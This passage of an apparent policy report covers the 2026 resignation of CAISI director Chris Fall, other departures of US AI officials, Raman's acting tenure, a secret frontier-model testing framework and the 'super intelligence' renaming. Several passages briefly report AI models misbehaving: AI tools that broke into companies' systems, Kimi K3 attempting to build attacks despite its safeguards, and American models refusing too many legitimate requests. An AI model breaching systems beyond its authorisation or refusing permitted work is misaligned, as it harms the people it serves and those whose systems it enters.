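Part of the fight was between Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to Axios, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in the response to advanced AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. The dispute over Anthropic's models made the rift worse. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said the two men were working closely together. Cairncross was holding technical meetings in Washington that month, so his work may have overlapped with Fall's. Axios does not put Fall on either side.

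Fall may have resigned over the export controls. The center's researchers apparently thought well of the safeguards on the restricted models, and if he agreed, he may have thought the controls unnecessary. However, the obvious time to resign in protest was mid-June, when the models were offline. By 20 July the government had lifted the controls, and Anthropic's customers had been using Fable 5 again for almost three weeks.

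Fall is unlikely to have lost his job for defying the order to stop publishing. The timing could raise that suspicion, because the center released its GLM-5.2 assessment on Friday 17 July and the news of his exit came the next Monday. But on Thursday 23 July, with Fall gone or on his way out, the center and its British counterpart published their assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The center would probably not have published a similar report so soon if the first had led to Fall's departure.

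A separate argument concerned Chinese models. That month, MeriTalk reported, the administration was considering sanctions against Chinese companies accused of "distilling" American models. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which can transfer some of its ability at much lower cost. NDTV cited an Axios report that officials were also looking for ways to restrict open Chinese models. The weekend before the resignation, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that regulation should address security risks and not protect American companies from foreign competition.

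The argument concerned Kimi K3 in particular, which Moonshot had launched on 15 July, two weeks after Anthropic put Fable 5 back on the market. MINT Research (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report in which AI researchers called the accusations against Moonshot "political" and "reckless". Some argued that fifteen days left little time for large-scale distillation. A Moonshot employee joked online that the company had trained a frontier model in that time.

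The center's staff were among the few officials who could measure how good these models were, so their results would have been useful to both sides. Fall had also told senators in 2018 that he thought competing in science worked better than trade measures. But these facts don't show that he resigned over sanctions. His views on the 2026 proposals are not on record, and the Kimi K3 dispute began less than a week before his resignation, too late to have started the search for his successor.

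### Fall's silence

Fall is not known to have publicly explained why he left. Officials who resign in protest usually want people to know, or have colleagues who tell reporters. Mitchell had two sources for the resignation, but her article gives no motive. The Washington Post's sources had explained Burns's removal within days.

But Fall had spent most of his career in or around the government and may have wanted to work there again, which would be a good reason to keep a complaint private. He may also have left for personal reasons that he had no need to disclose. A better job offer is less likely, because the Center for Strategic and International Studies did not hire him until October. He could have been discussing that position in July, but there is no evidence of it.

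### Reactions

The resignation caused much less argument than Burns's removal. In April, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, publicly attacked the decision to drop Burns. The news reports on Fall's exit quote no researcher or former official criticizing or defending the administration. They also include no response from the five American companies that had agreed to let the center test their models.

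Members of Congress had shown more interest in the center than in its director. MeriTalk mentioned Obernolte's wish to make the center a permanent part of NIST but did not quote him on the resignation. In a June letter, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to protect the center's work. He praised its experts as "a trusted resource" for leading AI companies but did not mention Fall.

The timing may also have limited Congress's response. The House left Washington that week and was not due back until 31 August, according to *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a science policy newsletter from the American Institute of Physics. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had testified before the House Science Committee on 22 July, two days after the news broke. Members could have asked him about the center then, but the newsletter does not report whether anyone did.

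The newsletter listed Fall's resignation among its smaller items, giving it two sentences between a court ruling on environmental grants and a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia. Its main stories were a White House report on research funding and an expansion of the Energy Department's AI program for science. Whitford was also restrained, describing the center as a "non-regulatory" team.

Other journalists thought the resignation mattered more. Quartz called it the latest disruption at an agency that had repeatedly changed direction. Stanciuc wrote that it removed an experienced official when the White House had no clear focal point for AI policy, and that much would depend on who got the permanent job and how much authority came with it. He also called Fall's tenure one of the shortest as head of the agency, which is true, though the center had had only three directors and Burns had lasted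 less than a week.

The center's testing seems to have continued. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out eight days after the model's launch, even though the center changed directors in between. The lack of a director would have mattered more in negotiations with the companies, the White House and the agencies that had taken over part of the center's role. Raman now had to represent the center in those negotiations while also learning to run the rest of NIST.

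## The AI officials who left the Trump administration in 2026

Fall was one of at least six officials working on AI who left the Trump administration, or announced plans to leave, between March and July 2026. The others were David Sacks, Collin Burns, Alexandra Seymour, Sriram Krishnan and Thomas Lind. Burns lost the center's top job in April, the only one of these exits that reporters described as a removal. Afterward, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a few White House officials had most of the influence over AI policy.

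### David Sacks, March

Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was the first to leave. He was a "special government employee", a temporary status that limited him to 130 days of service, according to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. He did not serve the days consecutively, so his term lasted more than a year. He had mentioned the end of his term in a Bloomberg television interview, and an administration official confirmed it on 26 March.

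The 130-day limit was a sufficient public explanation for why he gave up the post, although Stanciuc wrote that his exit, like Burns's, came without a detailed one. The limit doesn't explain why the White House had still not replaced him in July, as a CNBC report summarized by PYMNTS said.

Sacks moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which he leads with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Its members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The council only advises on policy, but Sacks kept his access to the president.

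He used it in May to oppose the version of the executive order on frontier models that Trump was about to sign. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) says he reportedly told Trump that companies were already working with the government before releasing models, including through the center's testing agreements, and that the order might slow American developers while they were only narrowly ahead of China. Trump called off the signing, and neither Bessent nor National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross received advance notice.

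Like Sacks, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk objected to the order, according to media reports cited in PYMNTS's *White House Cyber Policy Official Plans Exit*. Musk denied it, saying he did not know what was in the order and had not spoken to Trump until after the president had decided.

### Alexandra Seymour, May

News of the next White House exit came on 28 May, a week after the cancelled signing. Seymour was a senior policy official in the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government. Nextgov/FCW's *Top White House cyber policy official to soon depart* (2026) cited two anonymous sources who said she would leave within about a week. The sources gave no reason, and her next job was unclear. The office did not respond to a request for comment.

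She worked mostly on cybersecurity. According to *Alexandra Seymour*, a profile from INSA, an intelligence and national security association, she was the main staff member responsible for developing and carrying out national cybersecurity policy. A banking lobbyist who had worked with her said she had contributed to the National Cyber Strategy and to the effort to renew a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information. She had also advised a Senate committee on AI.

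Seymour is a borderline case for a list of AI officials, and none of the news reports that counted AI departures in July included her. But by May 2026, AI had become the most urgent subject in her office, which was drafting the executive order.

### Sriram Krishnan and Thomas Lind, June

Krishnan was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. Trump had announced the appointment in December 2024, according to NTD's *Former Musk Adviser Sriram Krishnan Leaving White House AI Role*. He was previously a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

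Sriram Krishnan announced on 6 June that he would leave at the end of the month. In a post on X, he called the job "the privilege of a lifetime" but gave no reason for leaving, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). He wrote that he wanted to help with some of the large challenges AI posed for the country. Constantin's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (2026) reported that he planned to do this by starting an outside institution for AI policy. Bloomberg reported that he would also remain an adviser, according to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs*.

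Krishnan was more directly connected to the center than the other White House officials who left. Constantin credits him with a central role in the AI Action Plan, which gave the center many of its tasks. He also helped broker the May agreements that let the center test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. Constantin writes that those agreements gave the government 30 days to review a model, but NIST's announcement didn't specify a period. The 30-day figure probably comes from the June executive order.

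Lind was head of policy at the Office of the National Cyber Director and a senior adviser to Cairncross. He came from the National Security Agency (NSA), where he specialized in Chinese cyber operations and counterintelligence, according to INSA's *Thomas Lind*. According to PulseAugur's *White House AI policy adviser Thomas Lind to depart*, an automated news digest, Politico reported that he planned to leave to spend more time with his family. The news probably came after Krishnan's announcement, because Politico called Lind "another" top AI adviser to leave in its headline. Axios was reporting his plans by 18 June. His last day is unclear.

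His departure was a serious loss for a small office. Politico's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leading the effort* (2026) reported that the office had roughly three dozen staff, compared with nearly 100 under President Biden, and that only a few of the current staff worked on policy. Frazier, citing the president's budget, gives a figure of 85 employees. If both figures are right, more than half of the funded jobs were empty. The office then lost two of its senior policy officials within weeks of each other. Horizon, which places technical experts in government, also noted in its June guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that several staff working on AI had recently left.

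Talcott (2026), in *Trump's White House inner circle is shrinking*, counted eight White House aides who had announced their exits by the end of August, including the press secretary and the White House counsel. Krishnan was the only one she linked to AI policy.

### Why the counts differ

In July, several news reports called Fall the latest in a series of departing AI officials, but they didn't all count the same people. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* called his exit the second leadership change at the center in three months. This count is the narrowest and easiest to check because it covers one job and two people, Burns and Fall.

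张 called Fall the third senior AI regulator to leave the administration that year, after Sacks and Burns. Those three did leave that year, but 张 wrongly presented their departures as three changes in the center's leadership, and none of them was a regulator in the usual sense.

Straight Arrow News wrote that the administration had lost its "third artificial intelligence testing chief in about a year" but named only Burns and Fall. The third could be Elizabeth Kelly, the center's first director, but she announced her departure in February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025) and left more than 17 months before Fall. Sacks's departure fits the period better, but he never ran the testing. The Straight Arrow News article mentions him only as an outside adviser, so the count may have come from another report that included him.

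All of these counts leave out Seymour, Krishnan and Lind. Including them brings the total to six between 26 March and 20 July. MeriTalk's figure of two is more useful for judging the center's stability. The wider total is more useful for judging how much AI experience the administration lost, though it depends on how much AI work a person must do to count as an AI official.

### Who shaped AI policy afterward

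In mid-June Axios reported that four people were running AI policy "for now": Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council. Lutnick's influence came mainly from the export controls he had just imposed on Anthropic.

Bessent's rise was the most surprising. Horizon noted that the Treasury had very little to do with AI policy six months earlier. That changed in April because Anthropic's Mythos model could find flaws in the kinds of software banks depend on, and the Treasury is responsible for helping to protect banks. Bessent met the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced the model. According to Politico's sources, JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon later told Bessent he was worried about how slowly the government was responding.

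Bessent also had better relations with industry than some of his colleagues. One Axios source said people saw him as "the more reasonable actor" in the Anthropic dispute, compared with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The June executive order gave the Treasury a leading role, but Horizon found little public information about which Treasury offices would do the work or how many staff they had.

Wiles did not usually handle day-to-day AI policy. She took part in high-level meetings about Mythos and, according to reporting cited by Horizon, pushed for the voluntary approach that the order adopted. At the end of August, Talcott still considered her the most important person in the White House.

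Much of Cairncross's influence depended on Susie Wiles. A former national security official told Politico that top priorities went through his office "because Susie Wiles trusts Sean so much". He had been chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee and head of a foreign aid agency, and told senators at his confirmation hearing that he had no technical background in cybersecurity. Two earlier directors, by contrast, had spent decades on digital security in the intelligence agencies but sometimes struggled to influence Biden's White House.

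Four current officials and five industry representatives told Politico that they doubted he could lead the response to models like Mythos, complaining that he moved too slowly and lacked expertise. His office had sent companies a list of questions, one of which asked what the government's most effective role would be. He introduced some meetings and then left them to his chief of staff, who had no technology background either. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said he was "doing excellent work".

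Some of the complaints appear to contradict each other. Bessent thought Cairncross was too slow, while three officials said his office had tried to rush the executive order through before other agencies were comfortable with the wording. Both could be true if the office started late and then hurried. But the critics were anonymous, and some may have worked for agencies competing with his for control of AI policy.

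Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. Frazier argues that the design of Cairncross's office made this kind of dispute likely. When Congress created the office in 2021, it made the director responsible for coordinating cyber policy but gave him few powers of his own, so his influence depends on the president's confidence. Frazier suggests that Congress give the director "primary responsibility" for cyber strategy by law, as it did for the US trade representative on trade.

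The June order favored Bessent without fully settling the dispute. It gave the Treasury programs to run, while Cairncross was mainly someone the responsible agencies had to consult. The order's section on frontier models also requires agencies to consult Wiles "through the National Cyber Director". Cairncross therefore had a formal part in most decisions about the review and could speak for the chief of staff as well as himself, but he did not have the final say, although earlier that year he had been expected to lead the work.

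Baasch was closer to Sacks and Krishnan. He had worked with them to get Congress to override state AI laws, and Axios's sources saw him as continuing their work inside the White House. Before joining the White House, he had helped set up a large data privacy enforcement team in Texas, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Congratulates Executive Team Members Joining Trump Administration*. He was more cautious about intervening in the AI industry. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes him saying in March that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" and that concentration did not seem to be a problem.

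Kratsios also provided continuity. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, an event host introduced him as one of the key forces behind the 2025 Action Plan. The June order gave him an advisory role, and a related presidential memorandum put him jointly in charge of planning the computing power national security agencies would need for AI.

Kratsios still worked on AI policy and research when Fall resigned, and Fall, who ran an office in the Commerce Department, had never been the White House's point person for either. This weakens CNBC's claim that the resignation left the White House without a clear point person on those subjects. CNBC was right that nobody had taken over Sacks's job, but that had been true since March.

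### A change of policy or ordinary turnover

The departures can look like part of a move from deregulation toward oversight. Sacks and Krishnan had helped design an AI policy that emphasized fast development and light regulation. Within three months of Sacks's exit, Trump had signed an order on reviewing frontier models and the Commerce Department had restricted two of them. Finance and security officials had gained influence over AI policy, which two technology investors had previously led.

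The timing does not support the idea that this shift drove Sacks out. He left in March, before the Mythos announcement in April that alarmed the administration. In May he still had enough influence to help stop the order Trump was about to sign, and Trump signed a weaker version in June.

The other departures do not fit the pattern well either. Krishnan had helped arrange more government testing, so a move toward oversight gave him no obvious reason to leave. Seymour and Lind came from the security side of the government, which was gaining influence. Burns had spent years researching how to make AI systems reliable, so an administration that only wanted stricter oversight would have had good reason to keep him. Baasch, who shared much of Sacks's outlook, stayed and became more important.

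Ordinary turnover explains most of the individual cases better. Sacks had a legal limit on his service, Lind reportedly wanted more time with his family, and Krishnan left after about a year and a half to start an institution. A Commerce official said Fall's job had always been temporary, although the department did not say so when it appointed him. Burns is the clear exception, because officials reportedly forced him out over his ties to Anthropic.

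High turnover is also normal for Trump's White House. The political scientist Kathryn Dunn Tenpas found that 29% of the most senior posts on the president's staff turned over in the first year of his second term, according to NPR's *Less personnel drama but still sky-high turnover* (2026). The figure was 35% in 2017, his first year in office, while the average for the six presidents before him was about 10%. Most people who left in 2025 moved to other government positions, often promotions, and fewer resigned under pressure than in 2017.

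By 17 June 2026, total turnover among senior staff had reached 37%, up eight percentage points in five months, according to Brookings' *Tracking turnover in the second Trump administration* (2026). The monthly pace was about a third slower than in the first year, so senior staff were not leaving unusually fast, by this administration's standards, in the months when the AI officials left.

These figures are only a rough guide to the AI posts. Tenpas counts senior staff in the Executive Office of the President, so her figures exclude Burns and Fall, who worked for the Commerce Department. Seymour and Lind may have been too junior to count. She also counts each post only once, however many people leave it, so even if she included the center, she would count the loss of its two directors as one departure. An analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, cited by Talcott, found that 11.4% of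 Trump's Senate-confirmed appointees had left in his second term, far more than in his first. But the six AI officials' jobs did not require Senate confirmation.

No published figure shows how many AI policy posts the administration had, so nobody can calculate their turnover rate. Six departures would be routine among hundreds of officials but severe among twenty. The cyber director's office is small, which suggests that the loss there was severe, whatever the reasons. Stanciuc thought the exits made AI jobs in the administration look "unusually precarious". That description fits the center's directorship, which two people had left in three months. It fits the White House jobs less well, because most of their holders seem to have left by choice or because their terms ended.

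## July to September 2026: Arvind Raman as acting director

Arvind Raman, a mechanical engineer and former university dean, ran the center from 20 July while running its parent institute, NIST. The Commerce Department had expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but Raman was still doing both jobs in early September. By then the White House had finished its framework for testing frontier models and was refusing to publish it.

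### An engineer of measurement

Raman came to the United States from India about 35 years ago to study at Purdue University in Indiana. In *Statement of Arvind Raman* (2026), he told senators that he arrived with a few hundred dollars and got by on a university loan and the Goodwill store. He has mechanical engineering degrees from the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, Purdue and the University of California at Berkeley, according to NIST's *Arvind Raman (Fed)*. He joined Purdue's faculty in 2000 and soon afterward spent a month doing research at NIST.

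His best-known research concerns the atomic force microscope, which moves a very sharp tip on a tiny, springy arm across a sample and records how the arm bends or vibrates. The forces on the tip change abruptly as it nears the surface, so the arm's vibration doesn't vary in simple proportion to what is beneath it. Raman helped other scientists recognize these "nonlinear" effects and use them to image complex materials faster and measure their properties. He also worked on human biomechanics and on manufacturing flexible electronics in continuous rolls.

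All of this is research on measurement, not AI. The center's evaluators face a related difficulty, because a model's test score depends partly on the software and prompts they use to test it.

Raman became Purdue's dean of engineering in February 2023. Purdue University's *Raman confirmed as U.S. undersecretary of commerce for standards and technology* (2026) credits his leadership with record research spending and a rise in the college's national ranking to the top four, and says the college now awards more engineering degrees a year than any other university. Purdue is not a neutral judge of its departing dean, and the 14-year tuition freeze that both he and NIST mention as an achievement began long before he was dean. But he had clearly managed a large technical organization. He had also directed a research program funded by the US foreign aid agency, according to Purdue's *Arvind Raman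 selected as the next dean of Purdue’s College of Engineering*.

### Confirmation and start

McKenzie (2025) reported that Congress received Raman's nomination to lead NIST on 2 October 2025, before the White House had announced it. The Senate Commerce Committee questioned him on 5 March 2026 and approved him 16 to 12 a week later, with every Republican in favor and most Democrats against. The full Senate confirmed him 46 to 43 on 18 May, according to Manufacturing Dive (2026). That vote covered a package of nominees, so it is a poor measure of senators' views of Raman.

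Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick swore Raman in on 30 June, but Raman had probably started work earlier. Purdue dated his new appointment from 1 June, and NIST posted a biography of him as its director on 2 June. In the department's account of Fall's exit, an official said on 20 July that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. That is easier to believe if he started on 1 June, because he would have been at NIST for seven weeks by then, rather than the three since his swearing-in.

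### Two jobs at once

As NIST's director, Raman already supervised the center's director. When he took on that role as well, in an acting capacity, the center no longer had a director whose only job was to lead it.

The arrangement had some advantages for the center. Raman is a Senate-confirmed under secretary of commerce, so he outranks any director the center has had and has better access to Lutnick. He also oversees NIST's other main AI group, the Information Technology Laboratory, which appears alongside the center in NIST's March slides, so he could settle disputes between the two without negotiation.

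The main disadvantage was a lack of time. NIST has about 3,400 staff, and its director is responsible for many programs unrelated to frontier AI. Senators' written questions to Raman, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026), describe some of this work. NIST had to approve states' plans for a $42.45 billion broadband program, and 14 states and territories were still waiting. It had taken over a national semiconductor research center after Lutnick voided a $7.4 billion agreement with the nonprofit that ran it. Senators from both parties were angry that NIST had withheld money from a program for small manufacturers, and hundreds of foreign researchers reportedly risked losing access to its laboratories.

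Senator Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, wrote that the manufacturing program's acting director reportedly held at least three jobs and spent two days a week at the program's offices. She blamed weak oversight for delays averaging 84 days in processing awards. The center is much smaller than the program and had senior technical staff to keep its tests going, so it could probably manage longer without a full-time head. But staff cannot easily represent it in disputes with cabinet departments, and a director with many other concerns may delay dealing with those disputes.

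The department faced no obvious legal deadline for ending the arrangement. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 generally limits acting officials to 210 days, but it covers only posts that require Senate confirmation. The center's directorship does not require it, so Lutnick could leave Raman in charge indefinitely.

### What Raman had said about testing

Raman's most detailed comments on AI testing date from March, when he was seeking confirmation and had reason to avoid controversy. He wrote that NIST should develop "the very best measurement science in the world for advanced AI systems". He wanted the center and the Information Technology Laboratory to focus on testing models and on "AI metrology", the science of measuring what AI systems do. He also promised to follow the AI Action Plan, including its call for evaluations of American and foreign models.

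Raman gave less detail about how he would do the work. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, asked how he would determine the conditions under which an AI system performs reliably. Raman repeated, almost word for word, an answer he had given to another senator. When John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked how he would balance the center with the Information Technology Laboratory, Raman listed tasks from the Action Plan but did not explain who would do each one. Nominees often answer this way, so his replies may reflect caution more than a lack of ideas.

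At the hearing, Raman spoke more about standards than about dangerous capabilities. He said he would "proudly play" the role of bringing industry and government together on a common AI standard, according to Nextgov's *NIST director nominee commits to support AI standards-setting, manufacturing* (2026). He argued that American leadership would build values such as privacy and free speech into the rules of international commerce. He said he was not in a position to comment on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

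Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, asked Raman to commit to returning NIST to an "apolitical mission" and stopping it from promoting left-wing ideology "under the guise of 'safety'". Nextgov attributed these phrases to Raman, but Zhang (2026), in *Senators Grill NIST Director Nominee*, reported that Cruz supplied them and Raman agreed. Zhang's version is more detailed and probably right. It makes Raman look less hostile to safety work, because he was accepting the chairman's wording rather than volunteering an opinion.

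Raman was also aware of the administration's political preferences. The day after he gave the committee a 35-page résumé, he replaced it with a shorter one that omitted passages on diversity programs and foreign aid. When Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked about this, he said the new version highlighted his most important work and that nobody had told him to make the change.

His record on publishing test results is mixed. He wrote in March that NIST's AI work would give "the broader public" critical information about the performance and reliability of AI systems. But when Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked him to keep NIST's facial recognition results public, he would not answer yes or no. Biometric Update's *NIST nominee pressed on AI standards, facial recognition oversight* quotes him as saying he did not know the program's status. The administration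 halted the center's public reports three months later, shortly before his swearing-in, and he is not known to have said whether he agreed.

Raman's statement at his swearing-in was about speeding up American innovation through partnerships with industry, according to HSToday's *Arvind Raman Confirmed as New National Institute of Standards and Technology Director* (2026). The statement did not mention the center or frontier model testing. He became the center's acting head three weeks later.

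### Testing in public and in private

The best-documented work from Raman's first weeks at the center is the joint British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the best American models, which the evaluators did not name. The evaluators also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build attacks. The center probably began the work while Fall was still director.

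AI testing continued openly elsewhere in NIST. In July, the Information Technology Laboratory started a voluntary program in which researchers submit models for tests on hidden data, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page. The first tasks involve analyzing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

In August NIST also released a draft guide for organizations that want to design their own AI evaluations, with comments due by 6 October (ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026)). Raman had praised this kind of measurement work in March, and it did not depend on the center. The administration's secrecy applied to the national security testing of frontier models, about which outsiders already had the least information.

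### The framework nobody outside could read

Executive Order 14409, signed in June, set a 1 August deadline for a voluntary process to review frontier models. On 3 August a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House would not tell Axios what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it.

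*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) described the tests as cybersecurity tests that would measure the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models. The White House official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

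White House staff went over the framework with companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. An article posted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, also lists Meta, Google and Nvidia. Three sources told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September.

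There is a good argument for keeping the tests secret, as the center does with some of its own questions. But the framework also has to cover who runs the tests, how long they take and what happens after a bad result. Publishing those rules would help few attackers and would let customers and foreign governments know what to expect.

The center's role in the framework is not publicly known. The officials the June order required the lead agencies to consult included Raman, as NIST's director, but not Fall. Raman also became head of the center on 20 July, which in principle gave it a better chance of influencing the framework. But he took over only 12 days before the deadline, when the agencies had probably settled most of the design.

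It is also unclear how the new tests fit with the center's existing agreements. A company might have to go through two reviews of the same model, or the agencies might rely on the center's results. The AI Now Institute complained in its article that, judging from leaks, the framework ignored many of the main concerns about AI safety. Readers cannot check that against the text, but Rozen's description of hacking tests suggests that the framework did not cover the center's work on biological and chemical dangers.

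### Questions from Congress

Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand and Adam Schiff, wrote to six senior officials on the day the White House announced that the framework was complete. In the letter, released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), they asked which agencies and officials were responsible for judging a model's risks, and requested an explanation of the center's role, among others. They also asked about legal authority, whether outside experts could take part in the testing, and how a company could challenge a decision. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days.

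The senators accepted that the government might have had real security concerns when it restricted Anthropic's models in June, but they objected that unpredictable restrictions could drive customers to Chinese models. They cited one Chinese lab's share price, which had roughly doubled after the June restrictions, though this is weak evidence because share prices rise for many reasons. Their stronger example was a company that OpenAI's models had broken into during a July test. It had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many of its requests.

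In a letter to Lutnick dated 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna asked for the specific reasons the center had stopped publishing reports, a question missing from the letter described above. He also asked for the specific reasons the center's May announcement about testing agreements had been removed, and how the department would measure the risks of Chinese open-weight models while the center had no permanent director. He objected to the missing findings on Chinese propaganda and set a deadline of 1 September.

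In one of the letter's questions, Khanna wrongly wrote that public reporting showed the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. Reporters had described Burns's exit that way, but not Fall's, and Khanna had written earlier in the letter that Fall resigned. The error gave Lutnick an easy way to dispute the question's premise without explaining the halt.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised the matter of the missing reports in June, though an Associated Press story on ABC News dated Congress's questions about them to August. Members of both parties expressed concern about the halt, but the August letters came only from Democrats.

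No public answer to Khanna or the five senators is known. Both deadlines had passed when CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

By August OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to the Associated Press. The company had practical reasons to ask, since a favorable result from a respected government tester would help it reassure customers after the July breach, and the center could not block a release if the result was bad. But a company with something to hide would gain little from better-funded testers, and the center's budget was small for the work the administration had given it.

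### The search for a director

In March, Cantwell had asked Raman to commit to ensuring the center had a permanent director. He replied that it was "premature to discuss specific personnel actions" before he had spoken to the department and the secretary. Four months later, he and Lutnick were both responsible for filling the post.

In his August letter, Khanna repeated an estimate of several weeks for the wait for a new director, which came from a report from the day Fall's resignation became public. Raman was still leading both organizations on 4 September, more than six weeks after that report, according to the American National Standards Institute column *Movers and Shakers* (2026). The column also noted that *Time* had named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI.

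The department had replaced Burns with Fall on the same day, so legal procedure does not explain the delay. Its experience with Burns may have slowed the next appointment. If some White House officials had objected to him because nobody told them about him in advance, Raman and Lutnick had good reason to get wider agreement on the next choice. Candidates also had reasons to hesitate. The last two directors had left within three months, and an applicant from an AI company might have to move to Washington and give up valuable stock, as Burns reportedly had. The administration had also not said publicly what part the center would play in its new testing framework, so candidates could not easily tell how much authority the job would carry.

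## September to December 2026: a new name, White House reporting and no permanent director

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By mid-October the center had a new name to match, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its official duties did not change, but in November the Associated Press reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By 5 December the center still had no permanent director.

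### The order on "super intelligence"

Trump had been complaining about the word "artificial" for more than a year. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the campaign to July 2025, when Trump launched the AI Action Plan and said the technology needed a different name because it was "pure genius". That December he suggested "supreme intelligence". On 19 September 2026 he asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to vote on several alternatives. Three days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that all American documents would now use "super intelligence". A State Department official instructed diplomats to change their papers, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, used the term at the UN the next day.

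The White House's executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), turned this preference into policy a week after the speech. The passage Hendrix quotes requires the executive branch to replace the old terms with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" "to the maximum extent permitted by law", and not to "acknowledge" the old ones. The legal qualification is necessary because existing laws refer to artificial intelligence and a president cannot reword statutes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, which put the deadline at 28 November.

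A definition would help, because the term already had another meaning. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, whereas the order applies the two-word version to the whole field, including ordinary software. A reader who sees "SI" in a federal document might not know which meaning applies, and that ambiguity is a particular nuisance for an office whose job is exact measurement.

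Officials and some business leaders took up the new term quickly. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit, and Mark Zuckerberg used the phrase on an earnings call. On 13 November, with flights across the country grounded, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI could be to blame. Mullin reminded him that "we call it 'SI' around here", though Hendrix thought Mullin might have been joking.

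### What changed at the center

NIST last modified its introductory page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, the day after Trump signed the order. The center's new name was in use by 14 October. Its abbreviation has one more S, and the A now stands for "Advancing" instead of "Artificial". The order's effect extended beyond the Commerce Department to the National Security Agency (NSA), whose AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center.

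Unlike the June 2025 renaming, this one did not change the center's mission. NIST's page for the center seems to be the old text with "AI" replaced by "SI". It still lists the Department of Defense among the center's partners, although the administration prefers "Department of War".

The page still describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, a phrase NIST (2025) used at the previous renaming. The description became less accurate when the June executive order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the voluntary review of frontier models.

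In October, the center and two of those agencies, the NSA and CISA, issued guidance on handling incidents that occur while developers are training or testing AI systems, according to the NSA (2026). In *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, Townsend (2026) counted ten voluntary practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The subject was new for an office whose mission emphasizes cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The joint guidance also suggests that the center and the security agencies could cooperate after their dispute in the spring over who should test models.

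On 24 November, NIST released a second document, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), in which it asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives the person using it. Uplift is central to the center's work on weapons, since a model that repeats what anyone could find in a library adds little danger. It is hard to measure from a model's test scores alone because it depends on what people could have done without the model.

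The center had continued to publish general guidance and material on Chinese models, although the Associated Press said in early November that it had "stopped publishing its research". NIST's list of the center's news includes the October guidance and, just before it, an item on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 14 August. The AP's statement is more accurate for American frontier models, on which the center published no assessments in 2026.

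### The September accord

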